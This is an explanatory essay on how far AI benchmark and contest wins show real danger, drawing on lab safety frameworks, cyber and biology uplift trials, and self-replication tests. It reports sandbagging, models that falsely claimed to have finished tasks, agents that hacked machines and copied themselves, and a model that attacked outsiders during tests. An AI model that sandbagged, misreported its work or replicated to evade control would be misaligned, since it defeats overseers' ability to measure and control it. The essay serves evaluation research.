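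In this example, a loss is less reassuring when elicitation is weak, lowering the estimate only to about 15%. A win is still about as worrying as before. A model that deliberately underperformed would have the same effect, however hard the testers worked.

If every system wins, 20 of the 100 winners are dangerous, just as 20 of the 100 entrants were. Winning then doesn't show which systems are dangerous, no matter how hard the contest would be for a person. As models improve, tests tend to reach the point where every model passes.

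Most contests reward similar skills, so a harmless system that wins one will probably win the next, and a fifth win adds very little evidence of danger. Five wins would raise the estimate from 20% to about 71% only if each contest provided independent evidence. Passing a single test that harmless systems rarely pass would be stronger evidence. If harmless systems passed it 5% of the time and dangerous systems 95% of the time, one pass would raise the estimate from 20% to 83%. Breaking into a network while its owners fight back might be such a test.

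All these percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The hard one to estimate is how often a harmless system would win, and people impressed by a win often forget to consider it.

### Test results in safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework listing capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. They define these capabilities by what a model could do or help someone do, not by a score. A low score can help them rule out a capability, and a high score can lead them to run more tests or add safeguards.

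Google DeepMind (2024) proposed running "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches an "alert threshold" gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If Google finds that a model has reached none of the listed levels, it treats the risk as acceptable, reasoning that the model shouldn't be able to contribute much to severe harm.

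That conclusion is only as reliable as the elicitation, so Google tries to test models with the kind of harness and computing power that other people would use. To assess whether a model can automate AI research, it also looks at whether its own research has sped up, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into automating research than it does.

In 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, partly because predefined tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold. For models that might sabotage their developers' work, the argument can at first rest mainly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add monitoring,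 limits on access, and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

An argument can take account of more evidence than a fixed test, but outsiders have a harder time holding a company to it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. Its commitments have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

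OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI calls a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the document doesn't describe the tests in detail, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

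OpenAI's handling of hacking risk shows how a contest-style score can affect a company's precautions. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and a successor scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity, and first treated one as High in February 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

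The capture-the-flag score had prompted OpenAI to prepare, but OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical only after harder and more realistic tests, in September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and had experts direct the model at a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in them and turned these into working attacks.

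### Biology as a contrast

High scores are a much poorer guide to danger in biology than in hacking. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about laboratory troubleshooting in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR (2026). AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models first beat people with biology doctorates on AISI's own questions in 2024. Agents in *ABC-Bench* (2026) matched or exceeded experts at biology tasks done on a computer. Models do less well when the questions are more like real research. *LABBench2* (2026) requires written answers and sometimes a search through files, and models' accuracy on it was 26% to 46% lower than on the test it replaced.

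In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners in a laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' filters against dangerous requests switched off.

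Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is good evidence that these models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

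The study's conditions could have biased the result in either direction. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to find, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, so they may have missed useful advice about what was in front of them. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

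Other evidence is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. That doesn't contradict the trial, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

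The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the AI company Reflection (November 2026), concludes that neither Reflection's model nor the rival Kimi K3 gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial had few participants, one of whom was a large outlier, and involved no laboratory work, so it provides very little evidence. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

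Biology differs from hacking partly because it requires physical work. An agent that breaks into a contest machine can use the same tools on a real one, whereas a model's biological advice usually has to be carried out by a person, who may not understand it or may lack the manual skill. This obstacle could become smaller as laboratories automate. In *ABC-Bench*, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

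### Tests of self-replication

Self-replication means an AI copies itself to another computer and starts the copy. It matters for loss of control because people would have to find and stop every copy. It also requires several things that contests leave out, so researchers have built separate tests for it.

AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining money or computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running without people regaining control. In the first round of testing, the best model did well on 15 of 20 kinds of task but couldn't pass identity checks like those banks use. The *RepliBench* paper judged that models at the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

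To do well, a model needed a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time meets that standard. The standard is reasonable for an early warning, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody.

AISI reasons that a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do them all could combine them to do so. Failing a task may not show that a model lacks the ability, because some models reported finishing tasks they hadn't started, and others noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to continue.

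In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together. Agents had to break into a prepared computer, copy a model and its harness to it, and get the copy working. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both copied a downloadable model because they had no access to their own weights.

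Both models gained full control of the target in nearly every run. The older one failed mostly at moving the copy and starting it. They would have scored about the same in a contest that tested only the break-in, even though their chances of completing the whole job differed more than tenfold.

In another experiment, a smaller downloadable model received one instruction and spread through three more machines in under three hours, with no human help. But the machines were easy targets because each had a single simple flaw, no active defences and enough power to run the model, and the agent had information about where to find them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines on the internet would probably be the main obstacle. A critic quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly".

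It's less clear whether a model would try to replicate without being told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gave agents realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service running, and Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to replicate under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a process that periodically shut copies down. But starting another copy is an ordinary way to keep a service running, so replicating in these tests is weak evidence of any wider tendency to spread. In December 2025 the UK government reported that no model in AISI's tests had shown spontaneous harmful behaviour, but the following July Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during AISI's tests.

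Good results on these tests no longer trigger much by themselves. Anthropic's first framework treated self-replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic demoted it to a checkpoint for further evaluation, saying that the levels it had first considered didn't justify those safeguards. That was easier to believe when models could do only some of the steps. Anthropic has since removed self-replication from its list of thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as a subject for research.

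### Three views of contest wins

Some people treat contest wins as an early warning because contests are cheap and quick. A false alarm may lead to only a few weeks of further testing, while a missed capability could do far more harm. Better tests often take too long to run first. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. OpenAI's experience also supports this view, since the high capture-the-flag score came about nine months before the company said it couldn't rule out Critical.

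But in the example above, 72% of the alarms would be false. This error rate is acceptable if an alarm leads to a better test, but not if it leads straight to a ban. The warnings also don't always come early. Spies had used Claude against about 30 organisations two months before OpenAI's model scored 76%.

Others regard a contest win as very weak evidence of what a system can do in the world, a view associated with the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They can point to the biology trial, in which models that outscored experts gave novices no clear advantage at the complete job. A contest also leaves out what makes real work difficult, so a harmless system can win almost as often as a dangerous one.

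Righetti, who helped run the trial, thinks it points to a lower risk than most experts had assumed, but warns that such trials may understate the risk. People take time to learn to use a new model, and other companies take months to build tools around it. In mathematics, those who extrapolated from olympiads to research were proved right within about a year. Weak evidence of danger also doesn't show that a model is safe. Low scores on biology tests used to help rule out risks, but models now outscore experts, so the tests no longer offer that reassurance.

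Another view is that general ability is largely irrelevant, because a system can do harm without it. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about a runaway AI than about criminals who use agents to automate known techniques. Criminals can also choose targets that suit the tool, so they don't need a system that copes with whatever comes up, as an employer does.

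This argument works best when a person is involved, but that person also makes the operation easier to stop, because police can arrest a criminal and a developer can close an account. An AI that had to avoid shutdown for months would need nearly all of the six parts, including some that nobody has tested well.

The view that harm needs no general ability seems right for crime that people direct. A hacking win is fairly direct evidence of that danger, because a criminal can supply most of what the contest leaves out. A win is much weaker evidence that an AI would be dangerous acting alone, as Kapoor and Narayanan's side would expect. It can still be a good reason to run a better test, since even a 28% chance that a system is dangerous would be far too high to ignore.
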